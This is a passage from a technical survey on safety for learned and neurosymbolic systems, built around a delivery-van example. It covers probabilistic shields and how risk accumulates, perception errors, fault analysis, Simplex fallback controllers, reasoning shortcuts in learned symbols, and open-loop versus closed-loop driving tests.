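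$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

A state that already violates the property has risk 1. Any other state has the risk of its safest action:

$$\text{risk}(s,h) = \min_{a}\ \text{risk}(s,a,h)$$

So the risk of an action assumes that the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose the delivery van is approaching a stationary lorry on an icy street, and the model divides the road between them into sections. If the van keeps going, it moves one section closer. If it brakes, it stops where it is with probability 0.9 and slides one section closer with probability 0.1. Once it has stopped, it can stay there, so the risk is zero.

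With one section left, braking fails one time in ten and the van then hits the lorry, so the risk is 0.1. With two sections left, the van is one section away if braking fails, and the safest action there has a risk of 0.1, so braking has a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Driving on always leaves the van one section away, so its risk is 0.1. The same calculation gives the figures for three sections.

| Sections left | Risk of braking | Risk of keeping going | Shield with a 5% threshold |
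|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% | Allows both |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | Allows only braking |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | Both exceed the threshold |

When one section is left, the shield needs a fallback. The fallback in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows the least risky action, which here is braking, even though the risk of braking is twice the threshold.

Small models are quick to solve. In the same work, computing a shield on a laptop took 0.1 seconds for a simulated motorway with two lanes and a fixed speed, and produced a table of 358 entries. With three lanes and variable speed, it took 50 seconds and the table grew to 232,216 entries. A table of that size is too large for a person to read, so explaining shields to people is a separate research problem.

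### How small risks add up

The threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole journey. Suppose that overtaking a parked vehicle carries a 1% risk because a child may run out, and that the van could stop safely afterwards. The risk is calculated as if the van will stop, so it comes to 1% and the shield allows the manoeuvre. But the van continues to the next parked vehicle, where the calculation starts again without counting the earlier risk, and the shield allows that manoeuvre too. After five manoeuvres the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, and the sixth raises it to 5.9%, above the 5% threshold.

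Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a bound on this accumulation. With a threshold $\lambda$ for each action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n'$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n'}$$

With a 5% threshold and 30 steps, the upper bound on the risk is 79%. The true risk may be far lower, but the proof does not guarantee that. The proof also requires a safe starting state and a permitted action in every state the system reaches. The van with one section left violates the second condition, and the theorem does not cover the fallback that lets it brake anyway. Looking further ahead does not improve the bound in general, because the bound does not depend on the number of lookahead steps.

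A designer can avoid the accumulation by setting the threshold to zero, as in the motorway experiment. This works only if the model contains actions with no risk. On the icy street, even braking early carries a tiny risk, so a zero threshold would block every action of a moving van.

Another repair is to give the system a risk budget for the whole journey. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risks allowed at each step sum to at most $\epsilon$, the total risk stays within $\epsilon$, provided that a known safe policy meets the same limit from every starting state. A van with a 5% budget could overtake five parked vehicles at 1% each and would then have to follow the safe policy. It might therefore avoid a manoeuvre in the afternoon that it performed in the morning on an equally safe street. The budget also covers only one journey, so keeping the total risk low over a thousand deliveries would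 require a much smaller budget for each.

### Misreading the state

All these figures assume that the shield receives the true state. Suppose one decision carries at most 1% risk given the true state, and the perception network misreads the state 2% of the time. In the worst case, every misreading causes a collision, so the bound rises to 1% + 2% = 3%. Even a perfect shield could only lower this bound to 2%. Over 30 independent steps, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

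Many misreadings do no harm. If the network underestimates the van's distance from the lorry, giving two sections instead of three, the van only brakes early. But if it overestimates the distance, giving three sections instead of two, the shield may let the van keep going, with a true risk of 10%.

Real errors are rarely independent, however. Mud on the lens affects every image until somebody cleans it, so misreadings come in long runs. The chance of at least one misreading may then be well below 45%, but a long run is more dangerous than a single error because the van gets no correct reading in time to recover.

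*Conformal prediction* replaces the single reading with a set of possible states. The engineer collects calibration images with known true states and scores each by how little probability the network gave to the true state. With 99 images and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. For a new image, the set includes every state whose score is no higher than the cut-off. This set contains the true state with a probability of at least 95% if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that all the images come from the same source and their order carries no information.

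The shield of Scarbro and colleagues allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the set contains "two sections" and "three sections", the van must brake. If it also contains "one section", no action stays below 5% in all three states, so the van is stuck and would need a failsafe, such as stopping or calling an operator. A higher target produces larger sets, and in a simulated taxiing task this reduced failures but left the vehicle stuck more often. With a 95% target, the vehicle completed more runs than with an ordinary shield, but with higher targets it completed fewer. The computation also grows quickly with the number of states, because the shield has to cover sets of states. The 15 states in the taxiing task form 32,767 possible sets, although a program can limit the work to sets that occur.

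The 95% is an average, so it can hide poor results for rare objects. Jha's *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models* reports a gap of this kind in the recognition scores of TrinityAI, a neurosymbolic perception system from the research institute SRI International. When half of each object was hidden, the system classified 93.1% of all objects correctly, but only 31.4% of bicycles. Bicycles made up about 1% of the objects, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

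The average also changes when the vehicle spends its time in different places. Suppose the sets contain the true state 99% of the time on open road and 59% of the time near obstacles. If 90% of the calibration images show open road, the average is 95%. If the vehicle then spends half its time near obstacles, the average falls to 79%. The shield can cause such a shift because it changes where the vehicle goes. Scarbro and colleagues collected their first calibration data from a vehicle that had no shield and chose actions at random, so the guarantee does not carry over to the shielded vehicle. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place and repeating the process, but have not shown that this restores the guarantee. They also have no bound for a whole journey with imperfect perception.

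### Allowing for uncertain error rates

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, separate two causes of shift. A new controller takes the vehicle to different states without changing the camera's error rates in each state, whereas fog changes those rates. Their method estimates the rates separately for each true state, so the estimates remain valid under a new controller. It also puts a confidence interval around each rate because the data are limited.

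While the vehicle moves, the method tracks all the probability distributions over states that fit these intervals and the readings so far. An action passes only if it is acceptable with a probability of at least $\beta$ under every one of them. If $\gamma$ is the probability that an acceptable action keeps the vehicle in the safe region for one step, the guarantee over $H$ steps is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}\big[\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\big] \ge \lambda$$

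Here $\lambda$ is the designer's chosen confidence that the intervals contain the true error rates. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the strictest setting in the tests, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. If fog pushes the error rates outside the intervals, the guarantee no longer holds.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a small learned controller, with 200 simulated runs for each setting. A run counted as failed if the vehicle left the safe region, and as stuck if the shield blocked every action. The results below are for the settings with the fewest failures.

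| What the shield uses | Taxiing aircraft: failed / stuck / completed | Grid with obstacles: failed / stuck / completed |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% / 91.5% / 0% | 1–2% / 98–99% / almost none |
| All readings, one estimate of each error rate | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 16% / 52% / 32% |
| All readings, intervals for the error rates | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 6% / 80% / 14% |

The interval method completed the most aircraft runs, but a quarter of its runs still failed. In these models, an action that is acceptable in the true state never leads to failure, so all the failures came from perception. In a second aircraft test with different perception data, the conformal shield failed less often than the interval method (12.5% of runs against 32%), mainly because it left 85.5% of runs stuck.

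Many of these interventions look unnecessary. In another test, a vehicle had to cross a grid without running out of fuel. With a shield that used only the latest reading, it completed about 97% of runs at a low threshold. A sampled version of the interval method, which takes less computation than the full method, blocked every run at its safest setting and so had no failures.

The full interval method was practical for models with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344. The sampled version ran on all four, but it has no proof of safety. Even the 82-state model, which describes a cart balancing a pole, is very coarse because it divides each of four quantities into only three ranges. With ten ranges each, it would have 10,001 states.

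### Deviations from the world model

The shield on the icy street is based on a 10% braking failure rate. It lets a van three sections away keep going and then brake with two sections left. If the true failure rate is $p$, the van hits the lorry with probability $p^2$, because braking has to fail twice. This risk stays below 5% as long as $p$ is below about 22%. If worn tyres raise $p$ to 30%, the risk is 9%, although the shield's calculation still gives 1%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls knowledge of these safety dynamics a strong assumption, and notes that most shielding methods make it.

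A model can also lack an event altogether, such as the lorry rolling backwards. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, study this for industrial controllers. The uncontrolled machinery is the *plant*, and a *supervisor* blocks some of its actions, much as a shield does. Their models contain no probabilities, so each transition is either possible or impossible. A deviation is a set of extra transitions added to the plant. The paper examines which deviations leave the supervisor's guarantee intact.

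One of their plants is a machine that puts finished parts into a buffer with room for one. The supervisor prevents overflow by admitting a new part only when the buffer should be empty. If the unloading mechanism runs but the part stays in the buffer, the supervisor admits another part and the buffer overflows. The guarantee still holds under some other faults, such as a failure to load the machine.

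Even this plant has 101 possible extra transitions and therefore 2¹⁰¹ possible deviations, far too many to check. Most are physically absurd, such as a machine that puts out parts without ever receiving any. The neural part, a language model, receives the formal models, a description of the equipment and the relevant physical laws, and proposes faults that could really occur. An ordinary program then checks the supervisor against every combination of the proposed faults. Shih and colleagues judged by hand which of the proposals were feasible.

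| | Machine and buffer | Radiation machine | Communication protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions one could write down | 108 | 64 | 2,048 |
| GPT-5.2: proposed / feasible | 18 / 16 | 9 / 6 | 16 / 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: proposed / feasible | 26 / 14 | 21 / 8 | 168 / 60 |
| Feasible and on both lists | 13 | 5 | 5 |

With GPT-5.2's list, the buffer's supervisor withstood 15 of the 18 faults, even when all 15 occurred together. The analysis of Claude's longer list timed out after 24 hours because its 26 faults have 67 million combinations, compared with 262,144 for 18 faults. The radiation machine was the Therac-25, whose design flaw led to overdoses, some fatal. The analysis found that the machine stays safe if the operator presses "enter" repeatedly, but not if the operator first selects the wrong beam and then corrects the choice. According to Shih and colleagues, this fault caused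 the real accidents.

The language model makes the check practical by listing the faults to test, but any fault it omits goes unchecked. An infeasible proposal only wastes computing time. For the communication protocol, Claude found 60 feasible faults and GPT-5.2 found ten, with five in common, so neither list was complete and GPT-5.2 missed at least 55. The guarantee is correct only for the listed faults. Newer models may miss fewer, but the method cannot detect an omission.

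### Gaps in the specification

If the van's model included steering, a shield for "never hit the lorry" would let the van swerve onto the pavement, because the property does not mention pedestrians. The shield would also allow an emergency stop with a cyclist close behind. For the Therac-25, the safety property was that the X-ray beam fires only when a turntable is in the right position. Proving this would not rule out an overdose from a wrongly entered dose.

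Engineers rarely receive a complete list of requirements. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements are spread over regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations, and that they sometimes conflict. "Maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the speed, the weather and the sensors' uncertainty. Even a complete specification fails if the system has learned an unintended meaning for a symbol such as "pedestrian".

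A shield can only enforce that something bad never happens. A care-home robot that never moves satisfies every such rule, but it also never brings the resident water. In the grid test above, the shield that used only the latest reading avoided obstacles in at least 98% of runs because it stopped the vehicle in almost all of them. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) proposes a component that recommends the next action instead of blocking bad ones, so it can also work towards goals such as "the water eventually arrives". After some preparation, most of these consultants produce each recommendation in a short, fixed time. But the system does not have to follow the recommendations, so a consultant cannot replace the shield.

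### Detecting unfamiliar input

The guarantees for perception no longer hold when the camera's surroundings stop resembling the calibration data, but a detector can at least raise an alarm when the input is unfamiliar. One method that Jha presents transforms the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the network's output, then measures how much the actual output differs from the prediction. For video, the transformation may drop or reorder frames. A difference much larger than those seen on familiar data suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

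Another detector looks for familiar objects in the wrong context, such as one that is an implausible size for the scene. On two collections of pictures with such objects, Jha's neurosymbolic detector scored 90.8 and 87.3. A network trained for the task scored 73.3 and 84.9, and a vision-language model by itself scored 23.5 and 26.8. These are the developer's own results.

The amount of computation depends on the number of transformations, since each requires another run of the network. False alarms can be a bigger problem. If a detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and checks ten images a second, it raises about six false alarms a minute on an ordinary street. The designer can require several alarms in a row before the van brakes, but the van then responds more slowly to real problems too.

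A detector of unfamiliar input can also miss cases where the world model is wrong. Black ice may look just like the wet roads in the training data, and the detector would then raise no alarm.

### Updating the shield

If the world model is out of date, engineers or the system itself can correct it and compute a new shield. When braking on the icy street fails 30% of the time, the risk is 9% if the van starts braking with two sections left and 2.7% if it starts with three. The new shield therefore has to make the van brake with three sections left instead of two.

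The first obstacle is computation time. The motorway shield with 232,216 entries took 50 seconds to compute, and a van at 30 kilometres an hour travels more than 400 metres in that time. The van would have to slow down during the computation or carry shields computed in advance for several road conditions.

The van also needs evidence that the model is wrong. If braking fails in three of ten attempts, the true failure rate may be 30%, but a rate of 10% would still produce three or more failures about 7% of the time. A system that updates after so few attempts will often become too cautious, while one that waits for more evidence keeps driving on ice with the wrong shield.

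*ProSh* (2025) does not need a known model. It pairs each state with a risk budget, the expected cost that the system may still incur, and updates the budget during operation. The budget only has to approximately match the risk of the following states, so the protection depends on how accurate this match is.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The runtime layer in the assurance stack of Zheng and colleagues follows the *Simplex architecture*, in which a monitor can trigger a switch that gives a simple backup controller full control. A shield can instead reject a single action and leave the learned controller in charge. Designers can combine the two methods, for example by using the shield to block isolated bad actions and switching to the backup controller when the shield's assumptions fail.

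The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. One way to ensure this is *reachability analysis*, which computes all the positions a vehicle could reach. In each cycle, the monitor calculates where the van could end up if the learned controller acted once more and the simple controller then took over. If all those positions are safe, the learned controller keeps control for another cycle.

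At 30 kilometres an hour, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the van needs 8.7 metres to stop. In a monitoring cycle of a tenth of a second it travels another 0.8 metres, so the monitor must switch when an obstacle is 9.5 metres away. If the road might be slippery and the van can rely on only half that deceleration, the switching distance rises to 18.2 metres. With this longer distance, the van would brake almost nine metres earlier than necessary on a dry road, even when the learned controller was about to steer safely around the obstacle.

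The reachability analysis must also finish within each cycle. A coarser calculation runs faster, but it usually has to include more possible positions, which causes more early switches. In return, engineers don't have to verify the learned controller, however large it is. They instead prove the properties of a braking routine, which may be simple enough to analyse completely.

This proof assumes, among other things, that the monitor detects the obstacle in time. It also assumes that braking to a halt is safe, which is not always true. A van that stops on a level crossing is in danger, and a drone cannot stop in mid-air without power, so its simple controller has to hover or land. The proof covers only a stated range of conditions. If the learned controller has driven onto ice too fast for the braking routine, switching to that routine will not prevent the collision.

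## When learned symbols do not mean what the designer intended

A shield that protects pedestrians acts on the symbol "pedestrian", so the system needs a way to connect that symbol to camera images. Designers often train a network to learn this connection from pictures, the correct driving decision for each picture, and a traffic rule that links symbols to decisions, without labelling which pictures contain a "pedestrian". This avoids the expense of labelling every object, but several ways of matching symbols to pictures may fit the decisions equally well. In a *reasoning shortcut*, a system gives correct answers under its rules while its learned symbols carry unintended meanings.

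### Red lights and pedestrians

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the network reports a red light whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car still makes the correct decision to stop, so training does not correct the network's mistake.

Such errors are easy to count. Leaving aside green lights, a scene contains a red light, a pedestrian, both, or neither. A relabelling determines what the network reports in each of these four cases. The middle column below lists the reports that lead to the right decision in a car. The last column lists those that would also work in an ambulance during an emergency, when it may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

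| In the scene | Reports that work in a car | Reports that also work in an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Red light | Red light, pedestrian or both | Red light |
| Pedestrian | Red light, pedestrian or both | Pedestrian or both |
| Both | Red light, pedestrian or both | Pedestrian or both |
| Possible relabellings | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

One of the 27 relabellings is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts. More pictures do not help, because all 27 give the correct decision in every possible scene. A network can also mix several relabellings by spreading its probabilities over them.

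If engineers move the network from the car to the ambulance, only 4 of the 27 relabellings still give the right decision in every scene. Another 8 make the ambulance wait at red lights when nobody is crossing. The remaining 15 let it drive on in at least one scene with a pedestrian. The fault appears only because the rule has changed, and the streets and the camera may be the same. This undermines one of the main attractions of hybrid systems, that engineers can change a rule without retraining the network.

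The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula. If $M$ combinations of symbols lead to the same decision, there are $M^M$ ways to relabel them, and multiplying these counts across all decisions gives the total. Adding stop signs as a third reason to stop raises the number of combinations that lead to stopping to seven, and the number of relabellings from 27 to 7⁷, or 823,543.

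According to the overview, a system that has learned shortcuts can make decisions just as accurately as one with the intended symbols, as long as the rules and scenes stay the same. But its explanations may still be wrong, for example if it reports that it stopped for a red light on a street without traffic lights.

### Sums of handwritten digits

Researchers often study shortcuts with pictures of handwritten digits. The network receives two pictures and their sum, but no labels for the individual digits. Suppose the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data rules this out. The first sum is correct only if the network reads 5 as 5, and the remaining sums then determine the other digits.

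With weaker supervision, the network can meet the training requirement without learning to recognise digits. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, describes a version with three pictures in which the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that labels every picture as zero satisfies this requirement, because 0 + 0 = 0.

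Designers can look for reasoning shortcuts before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a set of tests that includes a program for counting these shortcuts. For a rule about whether the number of ones among three digits is odd, the program counted 24 shortcuts when the training data covered every case and 192 when the data contained a single example.

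Larger tasks are harder to check for shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. The paper also shows that a designer can exchange each pair of symbols in turn, find that every exchange produces a wrong answer, and still miss a shortcut that rotates several symbols at once.

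### Accurate decisions from inaccurate symbols

These counts show which shortcuts are possible but not how often training produces them. In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system on digit sums and on the three-digit odd-or-even rule, using training data that included every combination. The first, DeepProbLog, computes the probability of each answer from the network's symbols and the rule. The second, Logic Tensor Networks, uses fuzzy logic, and the third used the semantic loss. For each system and task, they collected 30 networks with near-perfect answers. Between 83% and 100% of the networks in each group had learned a shortcut.

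A further experiment used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with either two even or two odd digits. A network can then read even digits as odd ones and still add correctly, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12. The three systems got most sums right but misread almost every digit. Their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and fall with both missed and false detections, were between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits.

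The BDD-OIA dataset shows the problem in real driving scenes. It contains about 23,000 dashcam pictures, and a system has to decide which of four actions are safe: driving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. The rules use 21 symbols, such as "red light" and "road clear". DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for symbols. Shortcuts explain only part of this low score. Even a network trained directly on symbol labels reached just 60.3, because the objects in these pictures are hard to recognise.

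To test the change of rule, Bortolotti and colleagues then generated artificial driving scenes with the same symbols. They trained five systems under ordinary traffic rules and tested them under the ambulance's rules. The table gives average F1 scores from ten runs.

| System | Actions, ordinary rules | Symbols | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
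| Network with some symbol labels, no rules | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network built on CLIP, a pretrained image model | 90 | 43 | 81 |

Every system did worse under the new rules. The two neurosymbolic systems lost 18 and 10 points and the plain network lost 46, which suggests that explicit rules help even when many symbols are wrong. However, the plain network's results varied widely between runs. The system built on CLIP lost 9 points and scored highest under the emergency rules.

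A better symbol score did not guarantee better actions either. The network trained with some symbol labels had the highest symbol score but the lowest action score under the emergency rules. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its low action score under the ordinary rules to a final layer too simple to work out the actions. An average over many symbols may also hide errors in the few that matter most, such as "pedestrian". The symbol scores of the plain and CLIP-based networks are less reliable because a separate technique extracted their symbols after training, which can add noise.

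### Remedies and their measured effects

The most direct remedy is to label some symbols as well as the decisions. On BDD-OIA, this raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39.4 to 60.5, about as high as training directly on symbols, but its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The labels did not help with left turns, because annotators had marked the relevant objects as absent in many pictures.

Labelling the symbols in some scenes does not guarantee that a network will learn their intended meanings in others. A flexible network can learn the labelled combinations of symbols and still use a shortcut for the rest, so in the worst case every combination needs a label. Twenty-one yes-or-no symbols have about 2.1 million possible combinations. Many cannot occur in traffic, but BDD-OIA has only about 16,000 training pictures.

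Researchers therefore combine labels with other changes to training. An *entropy term* rewards the network for using all symbol values about equally often, which discourages it from labelling every picture as zero. A *reconstruction term* makes a second network redraw the picture from the symbols and some information about style, which is difficult if a 2 and a 5 receive the same symbol. The table gives the symbol scores for the even and odd digit pairs.

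| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Symbol labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Labels, entropy and reconstruction terms | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single measure was enough for any of the three systems, but the combinations worked well for two of them. A designer could not have predicted from the first three rows that combining labels with the entropy term would raise DeepProbLog to 88.

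Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that share the same symbols. In a test with a few digit pairs, networks that learned only sums had a symbol score of zero, while those that learned sums and products together scored between 98 and 100. Added tasks help by ruling out relabellings. In the driving example, training under the car's and the ambulance's rules together leaves 4 of the 27 relabellings. If the vehicle must also switch off its engine at red lights, and only there, just the intended relabelling remains.

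The choice of tasks affects whether the learned symbols can be told apart. If the digits 4 and 5 appear only as a pair, sums and products cannot distinguish them, because the order makes no difference to either result. Finding enough natural driving tasks to separate 21 symbols may also be hard.

Designers can also restrict the network itself, for example by making it process each digit separately. When Marconato and colleagues did this, the share of networks with shortcuts fell to zero in the tests that covered every combination. But the restriction does not compensate for missing combinations, since all the networks in the table above already had it. It is also hard to apply to a street scene, where the network must first find the objects, which may overlap.

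Another approach leaves the shortcut in place but makes the system uncertain about the affected symbols. An engineer trains several networks and compares their symbols. If one network outputs a pedestrian where another outputs a red light, averaging them gives each symbol a probability of one half, and an ambulance could treat this uncertainty as a reason to stop. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes methods based on this idea, including one called bears. It warns that agreement between the networks does not show that their symbols are correct, since they may all have learned the same shortcut. On BDD-OIA, the entropy term, which also spreads probability over the symbols, raised DeepProbLog's symbol score by about 9 points, less than half the gain from labels, without reducing its action score.

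Users could also correct symbols while the system is running. A remote operator who reads "stopped for red light" on a street without traffic lights could replace the symbol with "pedestrian", and engineers could use the correction in later training. Marra and colleagues list this as a promising method but give no measurements. They note that it requires concepts that people can understand and act on. The operator also has to notice the error, which is difficult while the van's decisions are correct.

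The remedies have a poor overall record in driving. The 2025 overview compares ten, including most of those above. Researchers had tested four of the ten on BDD-OIA, and none of the four removed all the shortcuts.

### Tests in which explicit structure generalised

Explicit structure has helped some systems solve larger problems than those they were trained on. According to Marra and colleagues, Neural Logic Machines, networks built to work with logical relations, learned sorting and graph reasoning on small examples and then handled larger ones. Another system trained its neural and symbolic parts together. It generalised better than purely neural systems from short to long numbers in addition, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs.

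Foundation models can also benefit from working with a symbolic program. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions about family relationships in short texts. In one version, the model extracted the stated relationships and a program worked out the answer. In the other, the model reasoned step by step in words. The version with the program stayed accurate as the number of reasoning steps grew, while the other fell behind. Questions about pictures of simple objects gave a similar result.

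These advantages are real, but the settings are narrow. A sum of twenty digits is a new combination of the same ten digits used in a sum of three, and the designer knows that the rule of addition still holds. But when the delivery van reaches a rebuilt junction, the objects may look unfamiliar and the old rule may be wrong.

Addition is also an unusually favourable rule for learning the intended symbols. If the same network reads each digit separately and the training data include every pair, the sum of two equal digits fixes their value, because 3 and 3 are the only two equal digits that add up to 6. If the label only states whether two binary digits are equal, the network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every answer right. Good results on sums are therefore weak evidence that a network will learn the intended symbols from traffic rules, under which many different scenes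 lead to the same decision. Marra and colleagues treat generalisation through explicit structure as a hypothesis, and call for tests of how it depends on whether the rules are valid in the new setting.

### Foundation models as suppliers of symbols

Stein and colleagues argue that designers should stop training networks through the rules. They propose asking a foundation model which objects a picture contains and passing its answers to an ordinary program. They compared this method with two trained neurosymbolic systems, Scallop and ISED. The table gives the share of correct final answers for the best system of each kind.

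| Task | Trained through the rules | Foundation model with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 98% | 86% |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 97% | 71% |
| Family relationships | 40% | 79% |
| Questions about simple objects | 75% | 90% |
| Plant species from a leaf | 82% | 51% |

The trained systems scored higher on three of the five tasks. The foundation models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. The prompted models were less sensitive to image noise. In handwritten arithmetic, a small amount of noise lowered the trained system's score by 21 points and the prompted system's by 6. On the leaf task, the trained system lost 11 points and the prompted one lost 6.

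Stein and colleagues also examined the cases that the trained system got right and the prompted one got wrong. The trained system's symbols were correct in none of the cases involving family relationships and in only 14% of those involving simple objects. In one family story, the foundation model extracted the right facts, but the program lacked a rule needed to answer the question. The trained system produced a false fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which led the program to the right answer. This raised the system's score but hid the missing rule.

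The evidence on leaves is less clear. Ten people checked the trained system's symbols for leaves whose species it had identified correctly and the foundation model had not. They rejected the trained system's symbol in 59% of their answers about the leaf's edge and 60% of those about its shape. But they often disagreed with one another, and for texture their agreement was close to chance. The foundation model described one folded leaf as oblong, which is how it looked, while the trained system described it as elliptical, which is the shape of that species' leaves. It is debatable which symbol is correct.

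The proposal removes the cause of reasoning shortcuts. If a model is not trained through the stopping rule, training does not reward it for labeling pedestrians as red lights. The shortcuts can return if engineers later fine-tune the model on driving decisions alone.

However, the model itself still misreads some inputs. Gemini reported a metal cylinder as rubber and an unclear handwritten 2 as a 1. A score of 86% on sums of five digits corresponds to about 97% per digit, if errors are independent and never cancel out. At that rate, a system would get all 21 symbols of a BDD-OIA scene right only about half the time (0.97²¹ = 0.53). In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues raise the same concern about using foundation models to label training data, because these models can misidentify even basic concepts.

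A model may apply a word to different cases than its designer intended. For instance, it might not classify a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, although the local traffic code does. Marra and colleagues warn that systems that take their concepts from pretrained models can inherit such mismatches.

Misreadings are usually easier to detect than shortcuts, because training has not selected them for producing correct decisions. If the model misses a pedestrian on a street without traffic lights, the van makes a wrong decision, which an ordinary test can reveal. But if the model mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the van still stops and the test shows no error. Engineers would therefore still need labelled pictures from the streets where the van will drive to check the symbols themselves, though probably far fewer than for training.

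## Experiments in automated driving

Researchers usually test a driving system on recordings or in a simulator before it goes on the road. In an *open-loop* test, the system receives recorded images and proposes an action, and a program compares the proposal with what the recorded driver did. The proposal is never carried out, so it does not affect the next image. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out the system's action and computes the resulting scene. The experiments below that combine traffic rules with a foundation model are all open-loop, which limits how much they can establish about driving.

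### Why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree

Suppose the delivery van's planner drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second. In a test on recorded driving, each three-second prediction starts from the human driver's position, so the drift reaches only 30 centimetres and the planner scores well. In a closed-loop test, the van is two metres too far left after 20 seconds and may be in the oncoming lane.

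Two tests of planners trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and moved to Boston, where it keeps right, suggest how much results from recordings can differ from closed-loop results. In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024), which used recordings, the unadapted planner's path was on average only 0.63 metres from the human driver's. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a closed-loop case in which three of the four controlled vehicles collided and none reached its goal. One vehicle kept to the left, entered the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. The comparison is inexact because the planners differ, but the recorded test could hardly have exposed this fault, since every prediction began with the car already on the correct side of the road.

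Recordings can also contain clues to the answer. If the human driver has already begun to brake for a red light, a system that receives the car's recent speeds can predict "braking" without detecting the light. Each recording also shows only what one driver did, although waiting behind a parked lorry and overtaking it may both be reasonable. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, ran three rule-based planners on the same simulated scenes and found that they could make different choices. An open-loop test that used one planner as the standard would penalise the other two for choosing differently.

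Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrafficSignBench* that open-loop tests cannot reveal any traffic violations. This is true of tests that only measure the distance from a human driver's path. But a program can also check each proposed action against a rule, which would catch "accelerate" at a red light. It cannot show whether the van would have stopped before the line, because the van never drives in an open-loop test.

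Closed-loop results depend on the simulator instead. If the simulated drivers always brake when the van pulls out, a reckless planner will look safe.

### Rules that correct a model's decision

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, added traffic rules to a language model that also processes video. The model receives a few seconds of driving and the car's recent speeds, and proposes an action such as "accelerate". A separate detector looks for traffic lights and signs. The symbolic part is a *Markov logic network*, a set of logical rules in which each rule $f$ has a weight $w_f$. It gives every possible situation $\mathbf{x}$ a probability:

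$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_f w_f\, n_f(\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

Here $n_f(\mathbf{x})$ is 1 if the situation satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the most probable action differs from the model's proposal, the system prompts the model again with the correction.

Suppose the rule "do what the model proposed" has weight 2 and the rule "do not accelerate at a red light" has weight 3 (both weights are invented). If the model proposes accelerating at a red light, accelerating satisfies only the first rule and stopping satisfies only the second. The probabilities of accelerating and stopping are then in the ratio e² to e³, so stopping has a probability of 73%. If the detector misses the light, both actions satisfy the second rule, since it applies only at red lights, and the probability of accelerating rises to 88%.

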